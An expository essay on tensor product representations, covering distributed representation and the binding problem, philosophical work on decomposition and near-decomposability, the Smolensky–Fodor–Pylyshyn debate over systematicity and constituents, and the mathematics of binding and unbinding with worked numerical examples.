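# Tensor product representations and the search for symbolic structure in trained neural networks

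## Vectors, symbol structures and what it means to decompose a network

A tensor product representation (TPR) encodes a symbol structure, such as a sentence with its subject, verb and object, as a single vector (a list of numbers). The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed it in the late 1980s to explain how a neural network could hold such structures. Since 2019, researchers have also fitted TPRs to networks not designed to contain them, then checked how much of a network's behaviour remains when the fitted vectors replace the network's own.

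Linguists, logicians and programmers describe their subjects with discrete symbols in structured arrangements. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice back to Pāṇini's theory of language around 500 BCE. A neural network instead represents a sentence as a vector, a list of numbers with no obvious symbols in it. Yet networks now excel at language, mathematics and code, where symbols seemed indispensable. The paper investigates whether the vectors contain symbolic structure that people cannot see by looking at the numbers.

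### Networks and their vectors

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training makes many small changes to the weights to bring the network's output closer to the desired one. Units are usually arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer, written in order, form an activation vector. A layer of 512 units gives a vector of 512 numbers, or equivalently a point in 512-dimensional space. In this literature, a network's "representation" of an input is such a vector.

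The early work on fitted TPRs used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector, the state, with each item. In the encoder–decoder version, one recurrent network (the encoder) processes the whole input, and a second (the decoder) produces the output from the encoder's final vector. McCoy and colleagues' running example is ten copies of such a network that they trained to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. All ten scored 100% on lists they had not been trained on. This design is convenient to study because all the decoder's information about the input comes from the encoder's final vector, so that vector must contain both which letters occurred and where each one stood.

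Transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, have no such place. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector for each token at each layer. Components called attention heads carry information between the vectors of different tokens. A ten-token sentence in a forty-layer transformer has four hundred vectors, and anyone looking for the sentence's structure must first decide which of them to examine. In most language models, information also flows only forwards through the text, so the vector for an early word cannot reflect the words after it.

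### Distributed representation

The simplest code gives each item its own unit. The unit for the word "cats", for example, is active when that word is present and inactive when it is absent. A distributed representation uses many units to represent each item and reuses each unit across many items.

McCoy and colleagues argue that a vector can have a systematic organization that no human reader would notice. In an example similar to theirs, A, B and C stand for 1, 2 and 3, and two activations represent a pair of letters, so CA is [3, 1]. Each unit belongs to one position. If we replace the two numbers with their sum and their difference, CA becomes [4, 2], BB becomes [4, 0] and AC becomes [4, −2]. Neither unit now belongs to a single position, and a 4 on the first unit fits all three pairs. But no information is lost, because half the sum of the new numbers gives the first letter and half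 their difference gives the second. Units compute weighted sums, so a later layer can easily recover the letters.

Real networks show signs of the same thing. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical paper on explaining AI systems, discusses a case from the AI company Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons (another word for units) in a small language model and decomposed its activity into more than 4,000 features, each a pattern across neurons, for such things as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator, working blind, found the features substantially easier to interpret than the neurons. This comparison is more informative than the number of features, because the researchers choose how many features to look for.

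### The binding problem

Interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work internally, often assumes that a vector is a sum with one term for each concept present. This is one form of the linear representation hypothesis. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, if "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" has their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. The assumption has proved useful. In one language model, researchers found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

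However, a sum doesn't preserve the order of its terms. Suppose "cats" is [1.0, 0.5], "chase" is [0.4, 1.1] and "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3]. Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to [3.4, 1.3], and no decoder could work out from that vector who is chasing whom. The same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, the question of how a network (usually the brain) joins pieces of information that belong together, such as an element and its position.

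A separate vector for every combination of word and position, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object, would distinguish the two sentences. But 10,000 words in 20 positions would require 200,000 vectors, and nothing would connect cats-as-subject with cats-as-object. A network trained only on sentences with cats as the object would have to learn about cats as the subject from scratch. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to store such pairs whole, partly because they would need so many concepts.

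The alternative is to represent fillers and roles separately. A filler is an element of the structure, and a role is the position it occupies. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. In the fraction 3/7, the fillers are 3 and 7 and the roles are numerator and denominator. Each filler and each role has its own vector, and a fixed rule binds a filler to a role. Smolensky's rule is a kind of multiplication. The vector for the whole structure is the sum of the bound pairs. The same 10,000 words and 20 positions now require only 10,020 vectors, and the rule gives a vector for cats-as-subject even if the network was never trained on that combination.

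What counts as a role remains open. The Q in Q M Z is the first letter from the left, the third from the right, and the one just before M. The subject of "cats chase dogs" is also its first word, but in "yesterday cats chased dogs" the subject is the second word. We therefore learn rather little from the claim that a network uses fillers and roles until someone specifies the roles.

### Decomposition and localization

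If a network builds its vectors out of bound pairs, those vectors have parts. Philosophers of science have a vocabulary for such claims, which they developed mostly for cells and brains. Much of it comes from William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's book *Discovering Complexity* (1993), and Bechtel restates it briefly in *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997). Decomposition means identifying the component tasks that a system has to perform to do what it does as a whole. Localization means finding the components that carry out those tasks. Bechtel and Richardson treat both as useful but fallible heuristics.

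One can succeed at the first and fail at the second. We can tell without an experiment that a list-reversing network must keep track of letters and positions, but not where it does so. In the scrambled letter code above, each position is represented by a weighted combination of both units rather than by a single unit. Much of the difficulty in decomposing networks is of this kind. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that a network's mechanisms do not generally correspond to its neurons, attention heads or layers, and proposes dividing up the weights instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) counts the choice of parts among the field's core open problems.

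Decomposing a network into parts sometimes clearly works. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes how Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI sorted the neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, into families and traced how some of them combine to detect curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand according to their account, and the resulting curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. A wrong list of parts would be unlikely to pass this test. The case is favourable, though, because the neurons themselves were usable parts.

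Bechtel describes three stages that research on a mechanism often goes through. The first is simple localization, which assigns an entire activity to one component, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he placed articulate speech in an area of the frontal cortex. The second is complex localization, which divides the activity among several components that each do part of the work and pass the result to the next. The standard example is Carl Wernicke's 1874 account of language, which assigned different language tasks to different areas. In the third stage, researchers find feedback and come to see the mechanism as an integrated system whose components continually influence one another. Bechtel's example is Felleman and van Essen's map of vision in the macaque, which has 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of the possible number. Even in this system, some regions deal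 mainly with colour and others with shape or movement.

The components of an integrated system, in Bechtel's sense, keep their own tasks. They have enough independence, which Bechtel calls first-order independence, for an investigator to state what each one does. In a more extreme case, a system depends so heavily on its overall organization that no component has a separable task. Bechtel attributes this holistic view to some advocates of dynamical models of the mind, and argues that they overlook the middle ground of integrated systems.

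The 1993 book treats interconnected networks separately from integrated mechanisms, in a chapter called "Emergent Mechanism". Four years later Bechtel emphasised that networks can develop a division of labour. Part of his evidence was a system that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built in 1991 from three separate networks and a fourth that chose among them. During training on a simple task, one network learned to identify letters and another learned to locate them, although neither had been assigned its job. But the system was divided into separate networks from the start, so the experiment leaves open whether an undivided network would form parts by itself.

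The other evidence concerned the effects of damage. In a double dissociation, one injury impairs task A but not task B, and a different injury does the reverse. Neuropsychologists have often inferred two separate pathways from this pattern, but Plaut and colleagues (1996) produced it in a single network. Bechtel grants that a double dissociation therefore cannot establish separate pathways by itself, but adds that the network produces one only because its different regions do different work. Bechtel makes this last claim in passing and gives no measurements to support it.

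Bechtel also points out that a system's parts can have different tasks from the ones an engineer would list. James Watt's governor kept a steam engine at constant speed with spinning arms that rose as the engine sped up, closing a valve. An engineer writing a program to do this would list steps such as measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and computing a correction, but these are not the tasks that the governor's parts perform. The same concern applies to fillers and roles. Linguists and mathematicians defined roles such as "subject" and "numerator", and a network might well have parts that correspond to neither.

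### Near-decomposability

Having parts can also be a matter of degree. Most later discussions rely on the concept of near decomposability from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which he introduced using gases. In a very thin gas, the forces between molecules are negligible, so a physicist can treat each molecule as independent, and the system is decomposable. In a denser gas, the interactions are, in Simon's words, "weak, but not negligible", and the system is nearly decomposable.

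Simon's worked example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. The coefficient r<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of temperature difference. It is large if the cubicles share a partition, small if they share a wall between rooms, and zero if they do not touch. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and every coefficient outside the blocks is at most some small number ε.

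Suppose there are two rooms of two cubicles each. The coefficient is 1 per hour within a room, and each cubicle also touches one cubicle in the other room, with a coefficient of 0.01. After two hours, the temperature difference within a room has shrunk to about 2% of its initial value, while the difference between the rooms is still at 96%. Simon's general statement is that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. In this example, one temperature per room is therefore enough to describe the long-run behaviour.

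Simon gives no threshold for how small ε must be. Fewer systems qualify as the required approximation gets stricter, and the same building may count as nearly decomposable for one purpose but not for another.

Simon thought such systems should be common in nature, and he argued for this with a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other has to start again after every interruption. If the chance of interruption is one in a hundred each time a part is added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. By the same argument, evolution favours systems that can be assembled from stable pieces. The argument probably does not carry over to neural networks, because training usually adjusts all the weights of a complete network together rather than assembling it from finished pieces.

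Simon also suggested that complex systems without this kind of structure may largely escape our understanding, because following all their interactions would exceed our memory and powers of calculation. He did not settle whether we understand the world because it comes in nearly separate parts, or whether it only appears that way because we miss the aspects that are not separable, though he thought the first explanation was at least half the truth.

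Fitting fillers and roles to a trained network raises the same uncertainty. The sum of bound filler-role pairs often approximates the network's vector closely, but not exactly. The remainder might come from slight interactions between real constituents. Or the contribution of "cats" as subject might change with every verb and object around it, in which case the sum would be the researcher's simplification. An approximate fit therefore leaves open whether the network has constituents.

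## The claim that symbols only approximately describe a network, and the objections to it

In 1988, long before anyone tried to fit a symbol structure to a trained network, Smolensky argued that symbolic rules describe a network roughly as Newton's laws describe matter, very well under some conditions but never exactly. His critics held that a network either contains symbols in the full sense or cannot explain how people think. Most of this dispute took place between 1987 and 1997, when networks were small and often hand-built, so both sides relied mainly on argument.

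### Symbolic rules as approximations

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) defended a version of connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units. Cognitive scientists had traditionally held that the mind runs something like a computer program, whose symbols stand for the concepts we consciously use, such as "coffee" or "voltage". On that view, a fluent speaker or an expert physicist unconsciously follows rules much like the ones a beginner follows deliberately. Smolensky thought this was nearly right for deliberate rule-following, but he rejected it for what he called the intuitive processor, which handles perception, fluent speech and most other skilled behaviour.

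Smolensky's alternative starts from the network's equations. The state of the intuitive processor is a vector that changes according to numerical laws, with connection weights in place of a program. Concepts have distributed representations. In Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 model of the English past tense, for instance, the word "go" is a large pattern over phonetic features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", none of which means "go" by itself. Smolensky called the level of individual units subconceptual, and the approach subsymbolic, because one symbol corresponds to the activities of many units.

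Smolensky then claimed that a complete, formal and precise description of the intuitive processor is generally tractable only at this lower, subconceptual level. The word "tractable" makes the claim much weaker, because he allowed that an exact account in terms of concepts might exist in principle but doubted that it would be simple enough to use. He also distinguished the subconceptual level from the brain. Units resemble neurons in having continuous activity and adjustable connections, but they have no location in space and only one kind of signal.

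His clearest example is a network he built with Mary Riley that answers questions about a particular electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. One set of units represents whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each unit in a second set pushes the first set towards one combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, is therefore spread over many units, and no part of the network contains it as a formula. The network changes its activations hundreds of times until it settles on a state that matches as many of the allowed combinations as possible.

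Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network provably reaches the correct answer. It also determines the parts of the answer in nearly the same order as a rule-based program would. Anyone who tested it only under these conditions would conclude that it followed Ohm's law. But if the question contains contradictory information, the network gives an answer that breaks as few laws as possible, and if it has too little time, it makes more mistakes. Riley and Smolensky put the knowledge into this network by hand, so the example shows that such a system is possible but not that training produces one.

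Smolensky compared the two descriptions to Newtonian and quantum mechanics. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, since quantum theory has no perfectly rigid bodies with definite positions and speeds. It is still an excellent theory of heavy, slow objects, and physicists can show why by taking the limit of very large masses and very low speeds. Smolensky listed similar limits for networks. Symbolic descriptions should become more accurate as the number of units grows, as the network gets more time to compute or learn, and as the vectors in its memory overlap less.

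Suppose "cats" is [1, 0] and "dogs" is [0.6, 0.8], so the two vectors overlap. A unit that uses the first number to detect cats responds with 0.6 when only dogs are present. If "dogs" were [0, 1], the response would be zero, and the two items would behave like separate symbols.

Smolensky's comparison with physics also requires mathematical derivations. He held that a higher-level theory gives real explanations wherever the lower-level theory implies that the higher-level laws hold to a certain accuracy. A rough match between the two descriptions is not enough to show this. Physicists have such derivations for many kinds of systems, but in 1988 Smolensky could point only to a few small models like the circuit network.

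### Eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism

In his reply to commentators in the same issue, Smolensky placed his view between two more extreme ones. Eliminativists think there is no systematic relation between a network's equations and a symbolic account, so symbols are folklore that science will eventually drop. Implementationalists think the symbolic account is exactly right and the network merely carries it out, as a computer's circuits carry out a program, so someone who wants to predict what the program will do can ignore the circuits. Smolensky's position, limitivism, is that the network's equations are exact and the symbolic laws are approximations, and that we can use the equations to work out how accurate those laws are and where they apply. He also described a revisionist position, which holds that symbolic theory will become exact after some changes, such as using networks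 to model memory or perception.

Some readers missed that Smolensky was taking a middle position. Stephen Hanson took him to be a strong implementationalist, while David Touretzky thought he had written a manifesto for eliminativism. Touretzky raised the more useful objection, using the example of a thermostat that obeys the rule "if the temperature is below the set point, turn on the furnace". When the thermostat's switch closes, the contacts bounce, and Touretzky imagined the temperature wobbling for a few milliseconds. The rule doesn't predict the wobble, but nobody would abandon it for that reason. Touretzky wanted evidence that deviations from symbolic theories of language matter more than the wobble does.

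Smolensky answered that he would write equations for the bouncing switch and derive from them how long the rule fails after each switching. This is a fair account of limitivism, but it concedes to Touretzky that limitivism can be true of a system whose deviations are trivial. The symbolic theory of such a system contains nearly everything worth knowing. Similarly, whatever a TPR fitted to a trained network leaves out could be as trivial as switch bounce, or it could be something the network needs for its task.

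Stephen Stich objected that symbols might not exist, and compared them to caloric, the fluid physicists once used to explain heat. The caloric theory made increasingly good predictions, but physicists eventually concluded that there was no such fluid. Smolensky replied that the successor theory dropped the fluid but kept the laws of thermodynamics and explained why they hold. He agreed that symbols might turn out to be more abstract than traditional theorists had supposed. Stich and Smolensky disagree here mostly about what to call a "symbol", since they could accept the same equations and the same approximate laws.

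Robert Van Gulick questioned why exactness should matter. A network model is only an approximate description of the brain, so neither the symbolic level nor the network level gives a complete and precise account, and we should ask which level has the more illuminating generalizations. This seems to me a strong objection to Smolensky's claims about people.

 It has much less force against claims about artificial networks, because there the equations of the units are exact by construction.

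### Coffee with and without the cup

The circuit network illustrates approximate rules, while Smolensky's best-known example illustrates approximate constituents. At a debate in 1984, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the vector for "cup without coffee" from the vector for "cup with coffee". Smolensky worked out what this subtraction would give.

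Smolensky imagined units for crude features of the scene. Six of these are, in order, brown liquid with a flat top, brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, brown liquid touching porcelain, hot liquid, burnt odour, and upright container with a handle. A cup with coffee activates all six, which gives [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. An empty cup activates only the last, which gives [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1]. The difference, [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0], represents coffee, but only coffee in the shape of a cup's interior and touching porcelain.

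Pylyshyn's recipe works equally well with other contexts, and Smolensky mentioned a can, a tree and a man. Subtracting an empty can from a can of ground coffee might leave brown granules, granules touching metal, and a burnt odour. Only the odour is shared with the first version of coffee. Smolensky concluded that a network of this kind has a family of similar vectors for coffee rather than a single one, and that their similarity serves the same purpose as an identical symbol in a computer program.

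The constituents in the example are approximate in two ways: the representation of coffee varies with its surroundings, and some features belong to no single constituent. "Brown liquid touching porcelain" describes the relation between the coffee and the cup, and it ended up in "coffee" only because we subtracted the cup. If we had subtracted a puddle of coffee to find the cup, the same feature would have ended up in "cup".

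If coffee made the same contribution everywhere, "cup with coffee" minus "cup without coffee" would equal "can with coffee" minus "can without coffee". The distance between these two differences measures how much the constituents interact. Smolensky invented the features in his example to make the point, so it doesn't show how large the distance is in any real network. The amount of interaction would also depend on the list of constituents. If contact with porcelain counted as a constituent of its own, there would be less interaction left to explain.

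In the TPR method, which Smolensky introduced in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987), a filler's contribution depends on its role but not on the other fillers. In the coffee example, a filler's contribution also changes with the other fillers, so even the best TPR would miss part of the representation.

Processing adds a further source of error. Smolensky noted that in a linear network, where each unit just outputs a weighted sum, whole patterns follow laws of the same form as individual units, but most useful networks are nonlinear. For example, if one constituent contributes 3 to a unit's total and another contributes −2, a unit that replaces negative totals with zero outputs 1. Processed separately, the two constituents would produce 3 and 0, which add up to 3. A vector that is an exact sum of constituents at one layer may therefore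 not be one at the next.

### The systematicity dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that networks offer no alternative to a symbolic theory of the mind. Their central argument starts from what they called the systematicity of thought:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary.
2. This is a lawful regularity, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
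3. The only adequate explanation is that thoughts have constituents, which can recur in other arrangements, and that mental processes respond to how the constituents are arranged.
4. A network without such constituents therefore fails to explain systematicity, and a network with them merely implements a symbol system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn called a system classical if it meets the condition in the third step. They also said such a system has a language of thought, because the meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement, as in a sentence. They didn't deny that a network could be classical, since both sides agreed that one can build a general-purpose computer out of simple units. The argument therefore concerns what a network with constituents would contribute to psychology, and it cannot show that networks lack constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn's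 answer was that such a network would contribute an account of the hardware.

They were also unimpressed by the subconceptual level. Symbolic theories had analysed speech sounds, visual objects and word meanings into finer features for years, so a preference for small features does not distinguish a network from a symbol system. They were right, and a symbolic program could easily use Smolensky's coffee features. His proposal differs from symbolic theories in claiming that the laws governing whole concepts are inexact.

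Critics attacked different steps of the argument. Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that it assumes connectionists do without structured representations, though many had been trying to build them. Other critics denied that thought is systematic, or said they did not understand the claim. McLaughlin had been defending the argument for almost twenty years when he answered them in *Systematicity redux* (2009) by trying to state precisely what systematicity is.

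Smolensky tried to avoid both options in the fourth step. He accepted that thoughts have constituents, so he could use them to explain systematicity. But he held that a network implements a symbolic account only if the account exactly matches the network's behaviour at that level, and approximate constituents don't provide an exact match. If constituents change with their context, however, the ability to think that Mary loves John should carry over only imperfectly to thinking that John loves Mary. Limitivism therefore fits a mind or network that is nearly systematic, with some exceptions. It is harder to reconcile with perfect systematicity, unless context changes the constituents too little to affect behaviour.

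### The causal objection

In 1990 Fodor and McLaughlin replied that tensor products do not contain constituents of the required kind. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), quotes their criterion that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce a particular instance of it. Anyone who writes "cats chase dogs" also writes "cats". But a network that holds a tensor product vector has only the sum on its units. The vector for cats-as-subject is one of the terms in that sum, but it does not appear anywhere in the network.

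Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the constituents of a tensor product vector cannot affect what the network does, because they do not occur when the network holds the vector. But the explanation of systematicity requires processes that respond to constituents. At most, they thought, the vector represents a structure without having one, as a catalogue number can stand for a book without containing its chapters. They also wanted systematicity to follow from the architecture as a matter of law. Someone might design a network that represents both "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary", but if the same kind of network could just as easily represent only one of them, the design does not explain why minds that can represent one can always represent the other.

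The sum-and-difference code for pairs of letters, in which CA is [4, 2], is a good test of the causal argument. A network can reverse the pair just by changing the sign of the second number, which gives [4, −2], the vector for AC. The same operation reverses all nine pairs of A, B and C without recovering either letter.

We can still describe what happens in terms of letters. C in first place always contributes [3, 3], and A in second place always contributes [1, −1]. Changing the sign of the second number turns these into [3, −3] and [1, 1], which are the contributions of C in second place and A in first place. If the first letter had been B, the result would have had B in second place instead of C. In this sense the process is sensitive to the letters, although the network never contains a separate token of each one.

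Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that [4, 2] is also the sum of [4, 0] and [0, 2], and that changing the sign acts just as neatly on those pieces. A single vector gives no reason to prefer either division, but the whole set of vectors favours the letters. Any letter in first place can occur with any letter in second place, whereas a sum of 6 can occur only with a difference of 0. The letters recombine freely, as the systematicity argument requires of constituents. Whether a vector has constituents therefore depends partly on the other vectors the network uses.

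In work up to 1995, Smolensky answered by separating what causes a network's behaviour from what explains it. He argued that only the activations and weights cause the behaviour, but that we need the constituents to explain why the network computes the function it does. He later restated this as a research programme in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, which holds that networks compute functions we define over symbols, but do so by operating on numbers that have no conceptual meaning individually. This position is consistent with his comparison to physics, where Newtonian explanations don't require Newtonian bodies to exist at the quantum level. It will not satisfy anyone who thinks a psychological explanation must name causes.

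McLaughlin's *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997) is a partial reply to Smolensky's 1995 paper. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, took Smolensky's side and argued that tensor products can account for the systematicity of representations without implementing a classical system.

### Compositionality without concatenation

Tim van Gelder (1990) thought participants in the dispute had conflated two kinds of compositionality. In a concatenative system, such as written English, every complex expression literally contains its parts. A functionally compositional system needs only reliable general procedures for building a complex expression from its parts and recovering them. Tensor products can be functionally compositional without being concatenative. Van Gelder concluded that connectionists could have compositional representations and still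 reject the language of thought.

Functional compositionality is easy to achieve, however. We could encode a pair of letters by raising 2 to the value of the first and 3 to the value of the second, then multiplying the results. CA becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and AC becomes 2¹ × 3³ = 54. Factorizing the number always recovers the letters, so the code is functionally compositional. But multiplying by a fixed number won't reverse every pair, and the obvious method is to recover the letters, swap them and encode them again. In the sum-and-difference code, changing one sign reverses the pair. Being able to recover constituents from a vector is therefore little evidence that a network can use them in their encoded form.

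David Chalmers (1990) tested this second ability. He trained one network to compress simple active sentences and their passive counterparts into single vectors. A second network then learned to turn an active sentence's vector into the vector for its passive version, without first decoding it into words. It succeeded on sentences he had left out of its training. According to Aydede, Chalmers took this result to refute the claim that structure-sensitive processing requires explicit constituents.

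The experiment does show that a network can learn such a transformation from examples, which is more than my letter code establishes.

But success on new sentences does not show how the second network did it. It might have transformed the compressed vector as a whole, or it might have recovered the words in its hidden units and rearranged them there. The sentences also shared a few simple patterns, so the result may not hold for more varied language.

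Aydede argued that even if experiments like this one succeeded, the networks would still be classical. Fodor and Pylyshyn had defined a classical system as one whose representations have combinatorial structure and whose processes respond to that structure. This definition does not require concatenation, so whether the parts sit side by side or are superimposed in one vector is a detail of implementation. Van Gelder himself had described the two options as different ways of "implementing" compositional structure. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* reaches a similar view by different reasoning. It holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that their conclusion survives the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers.

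Aydede's argument succeeds against van Gelder but does not refute Smolensky. Aydede also says that implementation requires a precise and complete mapping between the two levels. A network that satisfies the two conditions only approximately lacks such a mapping. Once we set concatenation aside, the remaining disagreement is about how large the errors are and whether they matter.

### Definitions and measurements

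The participants did not settle the matter. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observed that many models by then supposedly met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether they did. According to *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, Smolensky later remarked that the exchange ended with neither side persuaded.

Part of the reason is that some of the questions were about how to define words. Fodor and McLaughlin stipulated that a classical constituent must occur whenever the whole does. By that definition, the superimposed parts of a tensor product are not classical constituents, and no experiment could change this. Under Aydede's broader definition, a network with the same weights and behaviour is classical. Researchers can use either definition, as long as they do not treat their choice as a discovery about the network.

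Researchers can test part of the causal objection. If constituents make no difference to what a network does, then replacing one filler's contribution with another's should not produce the output appropriate to the new filler. Researchers have since made such edits in trained networks. A successful edit would show that the network's later computation depends on the direction in which the edited constituent varies, which is the kind of dependence that structure-sensitive processing needs. It would not make the original constituent a separate token.

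Limitivism is also testable, although Smolensky stated its claims loosely. Researchers can measure how much a constituent's contribution changes with its context, and whether those changes affect the output. They can also check whether symbolic descriptions become more accurate as networks get larger or train for longer, as his limits suggest. An imperfect fit at one size is weak evidence for limitivism, since a poor choice of roles would also produce one. If the mismatch shrank steadily as the network approached one of those limits, it would be much harder to attribute to a poor choice of roles.

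Inspecting a trained network helps least with the demand that systematicity follow as a matter of law. Even a complete account of one network's constituents would not show whether other networks with the same architecture had to develop them. To establish that, researchers would have to train many networks on different data and see when constituents appear, or prove that the architecture and the training procedure guarantee them. The training data matter because training a network on every word in every position could make it systematic for reasons other than its architecture.

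## The mathematics of tensor product representations

Once the fillers and roles have vectors, constructing a TPR requires only multiplication and addition. Smolensky defined TPRs in his 1987 paper. His 1990 paper, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, supplied the proofs and analyzed trees and structures too large for the network.

### Fillers, roles and pairs

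Smolensky calls the choice of fillers and roles a role decomposition. It maps each structure to the set of filler-role pairs it contains. If the roles r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub> and r<sub>3</sub> are the first, second and third positions, the string aba becomes {a/r<sub>1</sub>, b/r<sub>2</sub>, a/r<sub>3</sub>}, where a/r<sub>1</sub> means that a fills role r<sub>1</sub>. The set is unordered, so only the roles encode how the letters are arranged.

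A decomposition is faithful if no two structures have the same set of pairs. Decomposing strings by position is faithful, but using a letter's neighbours as its role sometimes is not. Both aaa and aaaa have an a after the left edge, an a between two others, and an a before the right edge. A set contains each pair only once, so the two strings have identical sets.

Neighbour roles work better than positional roles when one vector has to hold two strings at once, such as ab and cd. Positional roles record only that a and c are first and that b and d are second, so ab and cd together get the same vector as ad and cb. Neighbour roles distinguish the two pairs because they record that a is just before b and c is just before d. They also suit some tasks, such as forming the English past tense, where the ending depends on the verb's last sound and not on how many sounds precede it. The mathematics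 is the same for any choice of roles, so we cannot predict from it alone which roles a network will use.

### Binding and addition

To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is the tensor product f⊗r, which for two vectors is the same as the outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is f<sub>i</sub>r<sub>j</sub>. A filler vector of 100 numbers and a role vector of 20 numbers give a matrix of 2,000 numbers. The TPR of a whole structure is the sum over its pairs:

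TPR = Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>⊗r<sub>i</sub>

Tensor product representations use addition to represent the "and" in a description such as "this filler is in this role and that filler is in that role". Like "and", addition does not depend on the order of the items.

Suppose the letter A has the vector [1, 2] and B has [3, 1]. The first position is r<sub>1</sub> = [1, 0] and the second is r<sub>2</sub> = [0.6, 0.8]. The string AB is then A⊗r<sub>1</sub> + B⊗r<sub>2</sub>:

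```
 A⊗r1         B⊗r2           AB
 1   0        1.8  2.4       2.8  2.4
 2   0    +   0.6  0.8   =   2.6  0.8
```

For BA, we bind B to the first position and A to the second:

```
 B⊗r1         A⊗r2           BA
 3   0        0.6  0.8       3.6  0.8
 1   0    +   1.2  1.6   =   2.2  1.6
```

The two strings have different matrices, whereas adding the letter vectors without roles would give [4, 3] for both. The same matrix entries encode both the letters and their positions. In the matrix for AB, the entry 2.8 is the sum of 1 from A and 1.8 from B, but this split can't be recovered from that number alone.

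The formula accepts any vector as a filler, including one between two symbols. For example, [1.6, 1.7] is 70% of A plus 30% of B, and we can bind it to a position like any other filler. Smolensky and several collaborators have developed theories of language that use such blends, under the name Gradient Symbol Systems. The TPRs fitted to trained networks, however, have mostly used a fixed list of separate fillers and roles.

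### Unbinding and crosstalk

To find out which letter is first in AB, we need a vector that responds to r<sub>1</sub> and ignores r<sub>2</sub>. In general, we need one vector u<sub>j</sub> for each role such that

r<sub>i</sub>·u<sub>j</sub> = δ<sub>ij</sub>

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and δ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if i and j are the same role and 0 otherwise. These are the dual vectors, or unbinding vectors. Multiplying f⊗r by u gives f times the number r·u. Multiplying the whole TPR by u<sub>j</sub> therefore removes every pair except one:

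(Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>⊗r<sub>i</sub>)u<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub>·u<sub>j</sub>) = f<sub>j</sub>

In the example, u<sub>1</sub> is [1, −0.75], because its dot product with [1, 0] is 1 and its dot product with [0.6, 0.8] is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The top row of AB gives 2.8 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2. The result is [1, 2], which is exactly A. The unbinding vector for the second position is [0, 1.25], and it returns [3, 1], which is B.

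Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact whenever each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If each role vector has N numbers, at most N of them can be independent. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that N or fewer such vectors drawn at random are almost certain to be independent.

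Exact unbinding can still magnify small errors when two role vectors point in nearly the same direction. If r<sub>2</sub> were [0.96, 0.28], which is close to r<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>1</sub> would have to be about [1, −3.43]. An error of 0.1 in the right-hand column of the matrix would then become an error of 0.34 in the recovered letter. Zhang and McCoy face this problem because training finds role vectors only approximately. They compute unbinding vectors with a regularized inverse, which introduces a small systematic error but magnifies noise less.

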